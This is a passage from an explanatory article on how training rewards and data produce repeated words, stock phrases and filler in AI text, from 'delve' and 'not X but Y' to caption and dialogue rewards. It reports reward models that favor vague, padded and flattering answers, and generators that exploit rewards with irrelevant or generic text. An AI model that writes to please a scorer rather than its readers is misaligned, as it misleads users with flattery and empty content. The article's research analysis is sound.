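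The case for blaming the reward is strong because OpenAI could inspect the scores and watch the habit grow during training. Comparing outputs for the same task also rules out that goblins were just more common in tasks with higher scores. However, an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. A cleaner test would score the same answer with and without the goblin, then repeat the training without the reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing either. The reward also doesn't explain where the habit came from, since training could only amplify mentions of goblins that the model was already producing.

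### "Delve" and the taste of human raters

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a company's rewards, so they have to infer causes from the finished models. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. They picked 50 words whose rise had no obvious explanation, such as a new virus or technology, and kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when writing abstracts.

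These words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in abstracts written by ChatGPT. The model was therefore probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training text, although OpenAI has not published that text. Juzek and Ward did not find the words to be especially common in any regional variety of English, although some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English.

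They also compared two versions of Llama 2, a base model with only its initial training and a model tuned for chat. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones for the base model, with entropies of 1.63 and 1.62 per word, but more predictable for the chat model, at 0.89 against 1.05. The difference between the models must come from the later training, but that included both example conversations and reinforcement learning from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The difference may also reflect features of ChatGPT's style other than these 21 words.

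Human ratings are a plausible cause, since hurried raters might treat certain words as a sign of quality. To test this, Juzek and Ward had 201 people in India choose between abstracts with and without these words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

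*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a larger follow-up, came closer to an answer. Juzek and Ward first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue the same abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, to choose between them. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the abstract with more of these words.

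Their main test finds this preference significant, but it treats all ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The results of a second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The preference also reversed in pairs where the wordier style included "nuanced", with that style getting 46.6% of the ratings. The study makes preference training a more plausible cause of overused words but doesn't establish it.

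Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain such a large increase. Reward models usually convert ratings into scores by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. A preference of 52.4% then corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.096. Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, and with β set to 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the favored abstract by about 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as common. To close the gap, the penalty would have to be weaker, the reward model would have to exaggerate the raters' taste, or something other than ratings would have to contribute.

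### Reward models that favor vague and padded answers

There is good evidence that reward models exaggerate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the risk that a reward model is responding to traces of the rewriting.

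For example, a specific answer to a question about the benefits of exercise explained that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer mentioned weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments per pair. They compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they differed more than half the time, and the reward models chose the vague or technical version much more often than people did.

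Models preferred the longer, padded version in 60.1% of cases and the version with list formatting in 89.5%. People mostly liked the lists too, so that preference was largely accurate. The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Some of these preferences can be traced to the ratings used for training. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. The reward models relied on such features far more than people did. Across the test pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

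Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by changing the training data. They took answers that raters had rejected, exaggerated one feature in each, and added the exaggerated versions as further losing answers. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the correction went too far. The reward models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

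The correction shows that a reward model's tendency to score vague text highly depends on its training examples and that developers can reduce it. However, the experiment did not test whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model writes less filler than one trained with the original.

### "Not X but Y"

Some stock phrases are sentence patterns whose words change. "Not X but Y" is useful for correcting a mistaken belief, but chat assistants often use it to reject something nobody has suggested.

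In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) measured this pattern and close variants in English texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were also at least a century old. Boggia blames human ratings and promotional text on the web, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The study did not compare models before and after preference training.

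In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reward models more directly, using the Mandarin version of the construction. Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers, who had answered different prompts. Another language model classified 307 of these uses, and the researchers checked its labels. Only four were wrong or misleading, but 52.8% were unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses. In a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, for instance, a model denied that he had the title because he finally won, although nobody had suggested that this was the only reason.

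Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models favored the pattern itself by changing "not X but Y" to "Y, not X" and leaving the rest of the answer alone. Three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68.3% to 76.8% of cases, excluding ties, even when the correction was unnecessary. A fourth favored it less strongly, and the fifth favored the new order. Because the two versions have nearly the same content, this is better evidence of a stylistic bias than a comparison between different answers would be.

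The same bias extends to "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase's frequency in research papers on language processing rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026. When GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of the 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words. Human raters and open reward models favored answers that contained it. Instructing models to be honest also made them use it more, perhaps because it is a convenient way to disclaim a stronger statement.

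Two of the researchers labeled individual uses without knowing where they came from, and each found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which ones. But a typical paper has several uses, and if each has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight has a chance of

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

of annoying that reader at least once. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that preference training overlooks this cost because raters judge one response at a time. A single disclaimer can make an answer seem careful, and no rating reflects how often the reader has seen the same move elsewhere. The sentence-by-sentence rewards for photo stories had a similar blind spot.

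If the reward favors what a phrase does, such as drawing a contrast, removing that phrase may encourage another that does the same thing. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a review, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Most of the new contrasts were additions, since the model seldom swapped one phrase for the other within a sentence. Developers can also train a model to avoid a list of overused phrases, and *Antislop* (2025) describes a method that does this with much less damage to the model than DPO.

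### What the training text supplies

Rewards can't be the only source of stock phrases, because models also learn them from text. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned without rewards to imitate human comments on essays. The model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the human commenters did.

Researchers can see when a habit appears by comparing saved copies of an open model from each stage of training. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used such models to study stock answers. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree," up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, while 31% of people in an earlier study named it first. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

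Parikh then gave the same prompts to three open models at each stage of their training. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

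The largest increase came from fine-tuning on examples, which is likelihood training. Part of that increase only reflects learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the prompt in some other way, so Parikh also measured the probabilities of about six popular answers to each prompt. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. The base models therefore already favored words like "oak", and fine-tuning made them produce those words more consistently.

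"Serendipity", by contrast, was a stock answer that likelihood training introduced and that preference training and rewards then made less common. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 answers, but the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. DPO reduced this to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

The evidence on sentence patterns is mixed. Peng and colleagues examined five families of open models, and "not X but Y" became more common in all of them after fine-tuning on examples. It rose again after DPO in the two families that had a saved model from that stage. In the preference data for those two families, the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the pattern than the rejected ones. Yet ten of the twelve open models used it less than people did, so these training methods did not reproduce the overuse found in commercial models. Zamaraeva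 and colleagues found no rise in Tülu 3 8B's use of "rather than" after DPO and reinforcement learning.

Later training can also remove a habit completely. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted the em dashes in essays that twelve models wrote on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two tuned Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so human writers can also have high rates.

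The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned version used none. Four dashes is a small sample, but the two tuned Llama models also produced none in about 40,000 words of the main experiment, so tuning probably did remove a small existing tendency. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the example answers.

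Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from web text written in Markdown, a simple formatting language that uses dashes for lists and dividing lines, and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. When told to write plain prose without formatting, GPT-4.1 dropped its headings and lists but still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words. The same instruction cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate to 0.19. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 used 1.43 per 1,000 words. Freeburg did not count dashes in any training dataset, and concedes that the theory is hard to disprove because it attributes high rates to later training that strengthened the habit and low rates to later training that weakened it. The dashes could also come from nineteenth-century books, as another writer has proposed.

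## Which rewards make captions, stories and dialogue less repetitive?

Rewards can reinforce repetition when repetitive text scores as well as fresh text, so an obvious remedy is to give repetitive text a lower score. This penalty is easy to implement by counting repeated words, but a generator can avoid it by writing new, irrelevant text. Researchers therefore usually combine a reward for novelty with one for relevance to the input.

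### A three-part reward for photo stories

Hu and colleagues, who noticed that storytelling systems repeat themselves when photos look alike, trained a system called ReCo-RL with a combination of this kind. The sentence $y_i$ for photo *i* earns

$$r(y_i) = R(y_i) + C(y_i) + E(y_i)$$

where R stands for relevance, C for coherence and E for expressiveness.

Relevance is an overlap metric with extra credit for naming the right things. A program collects the entities (such as "turkey" or "sign") that people mentioned when they wrote about the photo. The frequency F(o) of an entity *o* is its share of all those mentions. Each n-gram *g* in the generated sentence then gets the weight

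$$W(g) = 1 + \beta \sum_{o \in g} F(o)$$

where β sets the size of the bonus, and entities that no human writer mentioned add nothing. The weighted share of matching n-grams is

$$P_n = \frac{\sum_g c_{\text{clip}}(g)\,W(g)}{\sum_g c(g)\,W(g)}$$

Here $c(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated sentence, and $c_{\text{clip}}(g)$ is that count clipped as in BLEU. The relevance score is $\sqrt{P_1P_2}$, reduced if the generated sentence is shorter than the human ones.

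Suppose four of a sentence's six words match, one of them is "turkey", and turkey makes up 30% of the entity mentions. The ordinary share of matching words is 4/6, or 0.67. With β = 10, "turkey" counts four times while each wrong guess still counts once, so the share rises to 7/9, or 0.78.

With the bonus, a specific sentence can be right less often and still score as well on average as a vague one. In the earlier example, it had to be right 40% of the time. If the bonus raised its score when right from 0.6 to 0.9, 25% would be enough.

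BERT, a language model from Google, scores coherence by estimating the probability that a sentence follows the one before it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on consecutive sentences from human-written stories and on pairs whose sentences came from different albums. A sentence on the wrong topic should therefore score low, but an exact repeat might not, because it is on the same topic.

Expressiveness, the term that targets repetition, is the diversity score described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1:

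$$E(y_i) = 1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, \{y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\})$$

BLEU here covers only bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams. The table applies the formula to four possible sentences after "we had a great time ."

| Next sentence | Shared bigrams | Shared trigrams | Shared 4-grams | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "we had a great time ." | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| "they had a great time ." | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.26 |
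| "everyone enjoyed the party ." | none | none | none | 1 |
| "a penguin played the piano ." | none | none | none | 1 |

The expressiveness reward is easily large enough to remove the advantage of an exact repeat. In the earlier example with two similar photos, repeating the vague sentence earned 0.30 and the best alternative earned 0.28. With expressiveness added, the repeat still earns 0.30, while an alternative that shares no phrases with the earlier text earns 1.28.

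The expressiveness term does not penalize paraphrase or irrelevance. In the last two rows of the table, it gives full marks to both the paraphrase and the sentence about the penguin. A generator trained on this term alone could score perfectly by changing the subject with every sentence. With the other two terms included, the penguin sentence gets a lower total reward than a relevant new sentence. ReCo-RL also gave equal weight to continued likelihood training on human stories, which limits how much its sentences can differ from what people write.

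### Did readers notice the difference?

ReCo-RL scored 39.37 on expressiveness, compared with 30.41 for BLEU-RL. But expressiveness was part of ReCo-RL's reward, so the higher score mostly confirms that the training worked. Both scores are also puzzlingly low, because under the formula, sentences that share few phrases should score close to 100. The code probably calculated BLEU somewhat differently.

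The human comparison is much better evidence. Hu and colleagues took 500 sets of photos and showed crowdworkers two stories about each set. Three people judged each pair of stories on each criterion. The table gives the share of judgments that favored ReCo-RL, then the share that favored the other system, and the rest were ties.

| ReCo-RL compared with | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
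| BLEU-RL | 74.5% to 17.6% | 72.3% to 18.9% | 71.5% to 19.5% |
| Likelihood-trained model | 64.1% to 27.0% | 57.7% to 34.3% | 61.0% to 30.5% |
| AREL | 62.2% to 27.6% | 58.7% to 31.3% | 58.6% to 32.4% |
| HSRL | 53.8% to 36.1% | 51.9% to 38.0% | 53.3% to 38.6% |

Readers clearly preferred the ReCo-RL stories, but it is less clear that lower repetition was the reason. The instructions defined an expressive story as one with no repetition, an expressive style and concrete descriptions, so a vote for expressiveness could reflect any of the three. The results for the three judging criteria are also similar within each row, as they would be if readers picked a favorite story and then voted for it on most criteria. On the automatic coherence score, ReCo-RL barely beat BLEU-RL (12.74 to 12.40), yet readers chose it for coherence almost four times as often.

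In the table, BLEU-RL lost to ReCo-RL by a much wider margin than the likelihood-trained model did, even though BLEU-RL and the likelihood-trained model had nearly the same automatic diversity scores. The BLEU reward may therefore have done harm, with readers liking BLEU-RL's stories less than those of the likelihood-trained model it started from. This comparison is indirect because different people judged the two match-ups.

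Readers preferred ReCo-RL to BLEU-RL, even though ReCo-RL had a lower BLEU-4 score (12.4 versus 14.4). Its CIDEr score was higher (8.6 versus 6.7).

Hu and colleagues did not remove the terms of the reward one at a time, so their results can't show how much the expressiveness term contributed. The stories they print suggest that it reduced repeated phrases more than filler. ReCo-RL's story about a crowd in a street contains no repeated trigram, but one of its sentences is "we had a lot of people there to get a sign in the city", which is still vague and has a new ending that makes little sense. A story about a dinner contains "the turkey was delicious" and then "it was a delicious meal", and also says that everyone was having a great time.

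### Rewards against dull replies

Dialogue systems had a similar problem before photo stories did. In the mid-2010s, systems trained on film subtitles answered many questions with "I don't know", and two copies could get stuck saying "See you later" to each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a system with three rewards to prevent this.

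They began by listing eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". A reply *a* earns more if none of them would be a likely response to it:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|s|} \log p(s \mid a)$$

where S is the list, |s| is the length of a dull reply in tokens, and *p* comes from a likelihood-trained model. This discourages lines that lead to a dead end, whether or not they are dull themselves.

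The second reward compares a speaker's new turn with the same speaker's previous one. If $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the vectors that the model computes for the two turns, the reward is

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

An exact repeat has a cosine similarity of 1 and gets a reward of 0. A similarity of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 2.30. Comparing vectors can detect some paraphrases that counting shared words would miss, but the reward is highest for unrelated turns.

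A third reward therefore measures how well the reply fits the conversation:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{|a|} \log p(a \mid q, c) + \frac{1}{|q|} \log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

Here *q* is the line that the reply answers and *c* is the line before it. The first part is high if the reply is probable in that context. The second part uses a model trained in reverse, which estimates how probable *q* is given the reply. "I don't know" could answer almost any question, so it makes no particular question probable. This is another version of the test for generic filler, since it measures how well the text identifies its input. The total reward gives $r_3$ a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each.

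Li and colleagues trained the system by having two copies talk to each other for up to five turns. They compared it with a system trained only to produce replies that fit the conversation, as measured by the third reward. A test conversation ended when a copy used one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. Conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average with all three rewards and 3.40 with the simpler training. The new rewards penalize nearly the same behavior that ends a test conversation, so here too the human judgments matter more than the conversation length.

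Judges preferred the new system's five-turn conversations in 72% of cases and the simpler system's in 12%. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. A dull reply can seem acceptable on its own but still ruin a conversation, so ratings of single replies give developers little reason to avoid it.

Some repetition remained despite the rewards. In one printed conversation, the copies cycle through three lines: a question about age, "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Because two speakers are sharing three lines, each speaker's turn differs from its own previous one, so the second reward never penalizes the loop. ReCo-RL avoids this weakness by comparing each sentence with the whole story so far. This is practical for five sentences but could become too strict in a long conversation, where people have to reuse words.

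The system also tended to end its turns with a question, for example by giving its age and asking why the other speaker wanted to know. This fits a reward for lines that are easy to answer. But if the system asked the same question in every conversation, it could become a stock phrase that none of the three rewards would detect.

### Captions that fit only one photo

Reducing repetition and filler across a whole collection calls for a reward that depends on more than one output. *Compare and Reweight* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a captioning model trained with SCST that wrote "A living room with a couch and a table" for two different photos, although one room had a large window and the other had a painting.

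They propose a score called CIDErBtw, which measures how well a caption would fit other, similar photos. For each photo, a program finds the K most similar photos in the dataset. It then compares the caption *c* with the N human captions of each one:

$$\text{CIDErBtw}(c) = \frac{1}{KN} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{CIDEr}(c, c_n^k)$$

The score is an average over 25 comparisons, with five captions for each of five similar photos. A lower score means a more distinctive caption. The living-room caption scored 141.5 for one photo and 174.2 for the other, while the human captions shown for the two photos scored between 31.2 and 73.0.

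Training can use the score in two ways. One is to give distinctive human captions more influence, with the weight

$$w_i = \lambda - \alpha\,\frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j}$$

where $v_i$ is the CIDErBtw score of human caption *i*. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1.5 and α between 0.25 and 1.25. If α is 1 and the highest score for a photo is 73.0, a caption with that score gets a weight of 0.50, and a caption with a score of 40.2 gets 0.95. The other way is to subtract 0.4 times the generated caption's own CIDErBtw score from its reward.

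The table shows the results for the strongest of the four captioning models. The last column is the share of captions for which a separate search model ranked the right photo first.

| Training | CIDEr | CIDErBtw (lower is better) | Right photo ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 110.13 | 80.98 | 21.52% |
| Likelihood, then SCST with CIDEr | 125.13 | 86.68 | 23.38% |
| The same, with weighted human captions | 128.11 | 84.70 | 24.46% |
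| The same, minus the CIDErBtw score | 127.78 | 82.74 | 26.46% |

Ordinary SCST made captions more like the human captions of similar photos in all four models, which supports the suspicion that a CIDEr reward encourages generic text. In the search test, captions led to the right photo less often after SCST in three of the models, but more often in the one shown here. Part of the rise in CIDErBtw may only mean that the captions sound more like the dataset in general. The two changes to training reversed about two thirds of the rise with almost no loss in CIDEr.

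Wang and colleagues speculate that training gets stuck on common words, even though rarer ones could earn a higher CIDEr score. The ordinary reward treats all human captions of a photo equally, so the safest words are those that match every caption. They also suspect that regularization, which keeps a model's weights small, favors a small vocabulary. Weighting the captions raised CIDEr in all four models, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

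Twenty people compared captions from two of the models with and without the weighting. They chose the weighted version as more distinctive 69% and 72% of the time, and as more accurate 59% and 63% of the time. The weighting also helped them match captions to the right photo in a pair, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 74.3% for one model and from 75.2% to 79.6% for the other. These tests support the weighting, but they did not include the version that also subtracts CIDErBtw from the reward. Extra detail can be wrong, as when one caption said a train was under a bridge and it wasn't.

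A more direct approach is to reward a caption when a search model can use it to find the right photo. In *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that giving this reward too much weight can lead a model to repeat the distinctive words. Saying "red kayak" twice may help the search, but it reads badly. CIDErBtw carries less of this risk because it only lowers the reward for words that fit other photos and otherwise scores the caption with ordinary CIDEr.

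The 2022 paper also gives rare words up to twice the normal weight in likelihood training and trains the model against the captions of similar photos. Together, these changes raised CIDEr slightly, from 127.78 to 128.53, but made the captions a little less distinctive than the earlier method had, raising CIDErBtw (where lower is more distinctive) from 82.74 to 83.98.

### Rare phrases and whole paragraphs

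Descriptions of long videos combine both problems, because a paragraph can repeat itself and can also consist of phrases that fit any video. In ActivityNet Captions, a dataset of such descriptions, the most common verb phrase is "speaking to the camera". Song, Chen and Jin (2021), in *Towards Diverse Paragraph Captioning for Untrimmed Videos*, found that models used it whatever the video showed. To discourage such phrases, they added a reward for each token $y_t$,

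$$r_{\text{div}}(y_t) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g \ni y_t} \frac{1}{\text{freq}(g)}$$

where the sum runs over the *k* 4-grams in the paragraph that contain the token, and freq(g) is the number of times the 4-gram occurs in the training descriptions. A phrase that occurs once is worth 1, and a phrase that occurs a thousand times is worth 0.001. Since meaningless phrases are also rare, Song and colleagues combined this reward with CIDEr.

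One of the clearest experiments on this question separated the effects of two rewards, CIDEr and a rare-phrase reward. Before reinforcement learning, 2.75% of the 4-grams in a paragraph were repeats. Training with CIDEr alone raised this to 2.97%, and adding the rare-phrase reward lowered it to 2.63%. CIDEr scores rose at both steps, from 26.55 to 27.06 to 27.36, so the added reward did not make the descriptions less accurate. However, the differences in repetition are small, and the rate in human paragraphs was only 0.83%.

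The rare-phrase reward depends on how common a phrase is in the dataset, not on whether the paragraph has already used it. A rare phrase that appeared twice would receive the reward both times. The reward therefore mainly targets stock phrases, and any effect on repetition within a paragraph is indirect.

Song and colleagues reduced repetition without any reward by changing the model's attention. In the original model, attention stayed on the same few striking clips. The changed version brings in new clips gradually and gives less weight to those already described. This lowered the repetition rate from 3.17% to 2.80%, about as much as the rare-phrase reward did.

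Another option is to apply an overlap metric to the whole paragraph. Xiong, Dai and Lin (2018), in *Move Forward and Tell*, used SCST with two CIDEr rewards, one for each sentence and one for the finished paragraph. The paragraph reward can discourage repetition because a repeated sentence takes up space that a new detail could have used. The share of repeated 4-grams fell from 19.10% with likelihood training alone to 17.59% after reinforcement learning, while CIDEr rose from 12.81 to 14.15.

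This result seems to conflict with the increase that Song and colleagues found with CIDEr alone, since they also scored whole paragraphs. But the starting models were very different. A paragraph-level metric may reduce heavy repetition in a weak model but do little for a model that rarely repeats itself. Xiong and colleagues did not test the sentence and paragraph rewards separately, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from scoring the whole text.

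### Rewarding the absence of repetition directly

The repetition score itself can serve as a reward. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles with the reward

$$R = 1 - \text{repetition score on 4-grams}$$

They alternated this with likelihood training and with unlikelihood training, the method that Welleck and colleagues had introduced to lower the probability of tokens that would repeat earlier text. (Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues instead penalized repeated trigrams during self-critical training, which changes the decoding and leaves the reward alone.)

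With greedy decoding, the small GPT-2 model had an average repetition score of 0.056 after unlikelihood training alone and 0.032 with the reward but no unlikelihood training. With both, the score was between 0.005 and 0.009, depending on the settings, which is close to the 0.006 that Welleck and colleagues measured in human text. The model also predicted human-written text about as well as before, which suggests that it became less repetitive without getting worse at writing.

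Most of this advantage disappeared when Lagutin and colleagues sampled from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. All the methods then had average scores between 0.006 and 0.007. The reward is therefore most useful for greedy decoding, where repetition is worst.

Lagutin and colleagues also tried rewarding each token separately, for example according to whether it completed an n-gram that had not appeared before. A single reward for the whole text, minus the average reward of the batch, worked best, even though per-token rewards identify exactly where the repetition occurs.

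Recent captioning systems often use a simpler signal, the length of the output. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVoCaDO*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to describe both the pictures and the sound in videos. They first fine-tuned it on 107,000 captions and then applied GRPO with three rewards. One gives credit for mentioning items on a checklist of key points, and another for reporting dialogue and its speakers correctly. The third depends only on the caption's length ℓ, presumably in tokens:

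$$R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \ell < 2048 \\ (4096 - \ell)/2048 & 2048 \le \ell < 4096 \\ 0 & \ell \ge 4096 \end{cases}$$

The table shows how often captions collapsed into repetition on two sets of test videos as the rewards were added.

| Training | video-SALMONN-2 videos | Daily-Omni videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| GRPO with the dialogue reward | 2.4% | 6.0% |
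| GRPO with the dialogue and checklist rewards | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with all three rewards | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The length reward reduced collapses by 80% to 90%, and the captions were at least as accurate as before. Further fine-tuning on the 2,000 videos used for GRPO left the collapse rates at 2.9% and 5.3%, so the extra training data doesn't explain the drop. The reward works because a looping caption usually runs to the length limit, where the length reward is zero. The checklist can't prevent loops, because a caption can cover every key point and then loop without losing points. But the length reward has no effect on repetition in shorter captions. A 500-token caption would get the full length reward even if half of it were filler.

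Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoCaptioner*, use a language model to detect repetition of meaning. Their system describes videos from cameras that people wear, as a series of timed steps. The reward for such a description is

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{fact}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{time}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{style}}$$

where the first two terms measure factual accuracy and timing. For the style term, one judge flags steps that describe hand movements without saying what they accomplish, and another flags steps with a sentence that only restates background given earlier. The style score is the share of steps that neither judge flags. If two of ten steps are flagged, the total reward falls by 0.04.

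Ordinary captions score between 0 and 1, but a caption that degenerates into repetition gets −1, however accurate its first half was. Without this penalty, a caption that started repeating late could still get most of the credit for facts.

In GRPO, such a low score also affects the other captions in the group. Suppose seven of eight captions score between 0.60 and 0.80, evenly spread around 0.70, and the eighth is a loop. If the loop scores −1, its advantage is about −2.6, and even the worst of the other captions gets a positive advantage of about 0.2. If the loop scores 0, its advantage is almost the same, but the worst of the other captions gets about −0.05. The harsher score therefore adds little pressure against the loop and makes training less able to discourage mediocre captions in that group. This harm should be small if loops are rare.

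Removing the style reward lowered the system's score for matching human timelines from 75.51 to 73.22 and barely changed a word-overlap score. These scores help check that the style reward does no harm, but neither measures redundancy. The −1 rule also stayed in place throughout, so the comparisons don't show how much that rule contributed.

### Letting the system write nothing

All the photo-story systems had to write a sentence for every photo, even if nothing new had happened since the last one. That requirement itself causes repetition and filler, which a person telling the story could avoid by skipping the photo.

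Xiong and colleagues' video system first finds clips that may be worth describing, many of which overlap. A selection network then goes through the clips in order and selects which ones to describe. When another system described every clip it found, 64.05% of the 4-grams in its paragraphs were repeats. Discarding clips that overlapped heavily in time reduced this to 23.98%.

The repetition rate fell from 27.62% to 17.59% when the selection network received the captioning network's internal state from the end of the last sentence, which carries information about what the paragraph has already covered. Reinforcement learning in the same system lowered the rate by 1.5 percentage points, so choosing what to describe evidently reduced repetition more than rewarding the descriptions did. Even when people had marked the events to describe, the rate was 15.88%, so skipping clips can't eliminate the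 repetition entirely.

Assistants that watch live video must continually choose whether to speak. A useful one might warn a driver of a likely collision or remind someone of a missed step in a repair, and otherwise stay silent. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 533 tasks of this kind. Most of the models were built to answer questions about finished videos, so the researchers showed them the video in one-second steps and asked at each step whether to respond.

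Their score penalizes both delay and repetition. A response to an event earns

$$s = c\,e^{-0.05\,|t - \tau|}$$

where *c* is its accuracy from 0 to 1, *t* is the time of the response and τ is the ideal time, both in seconds. If a model responds to the same event several times, it gets the best of those scores divided by the number of responses. A correct warning that comes two seconds late earns 0.90. If the model gives the same warning three times, it earns 0.30.

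The best model averaged only 46.59 out of 100. Models built for finished videos tended to keep responding, often repeating themselves, even though their instructions explained when to stay silent. Models trained for live video often responded late or not at all.

Silence can become a safe choice, much like "we had a great time". The tasks average about 1.6 events each, and many of the videos last for minutes. A model that decides every second whether to speak would be right most of the time if it never spoke. A reward for correct decisions would have to give extra weight to the few moments that call for a response, or training could replace repetition with silence. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on additional examples, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It improved on several tasks, but unevenly.

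## Do repetition penalties help when models are trained to reason?

Training for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer, so a loop in the chain of thought lowers the reward only if the model reaches its length limit before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reported that the model had problems with endless repetition, poor readability and mixing languages. So a model can loop even if it did not learn from a teacher's text.

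Developers can lower the reward for repeated n-grams, as researchers did for captions and stories. This is riskier for reasoning, because a careful solution has to repeat some text. The model may restate an equation before changing it, or redo a calculation to check it.

### When longer answers earn more

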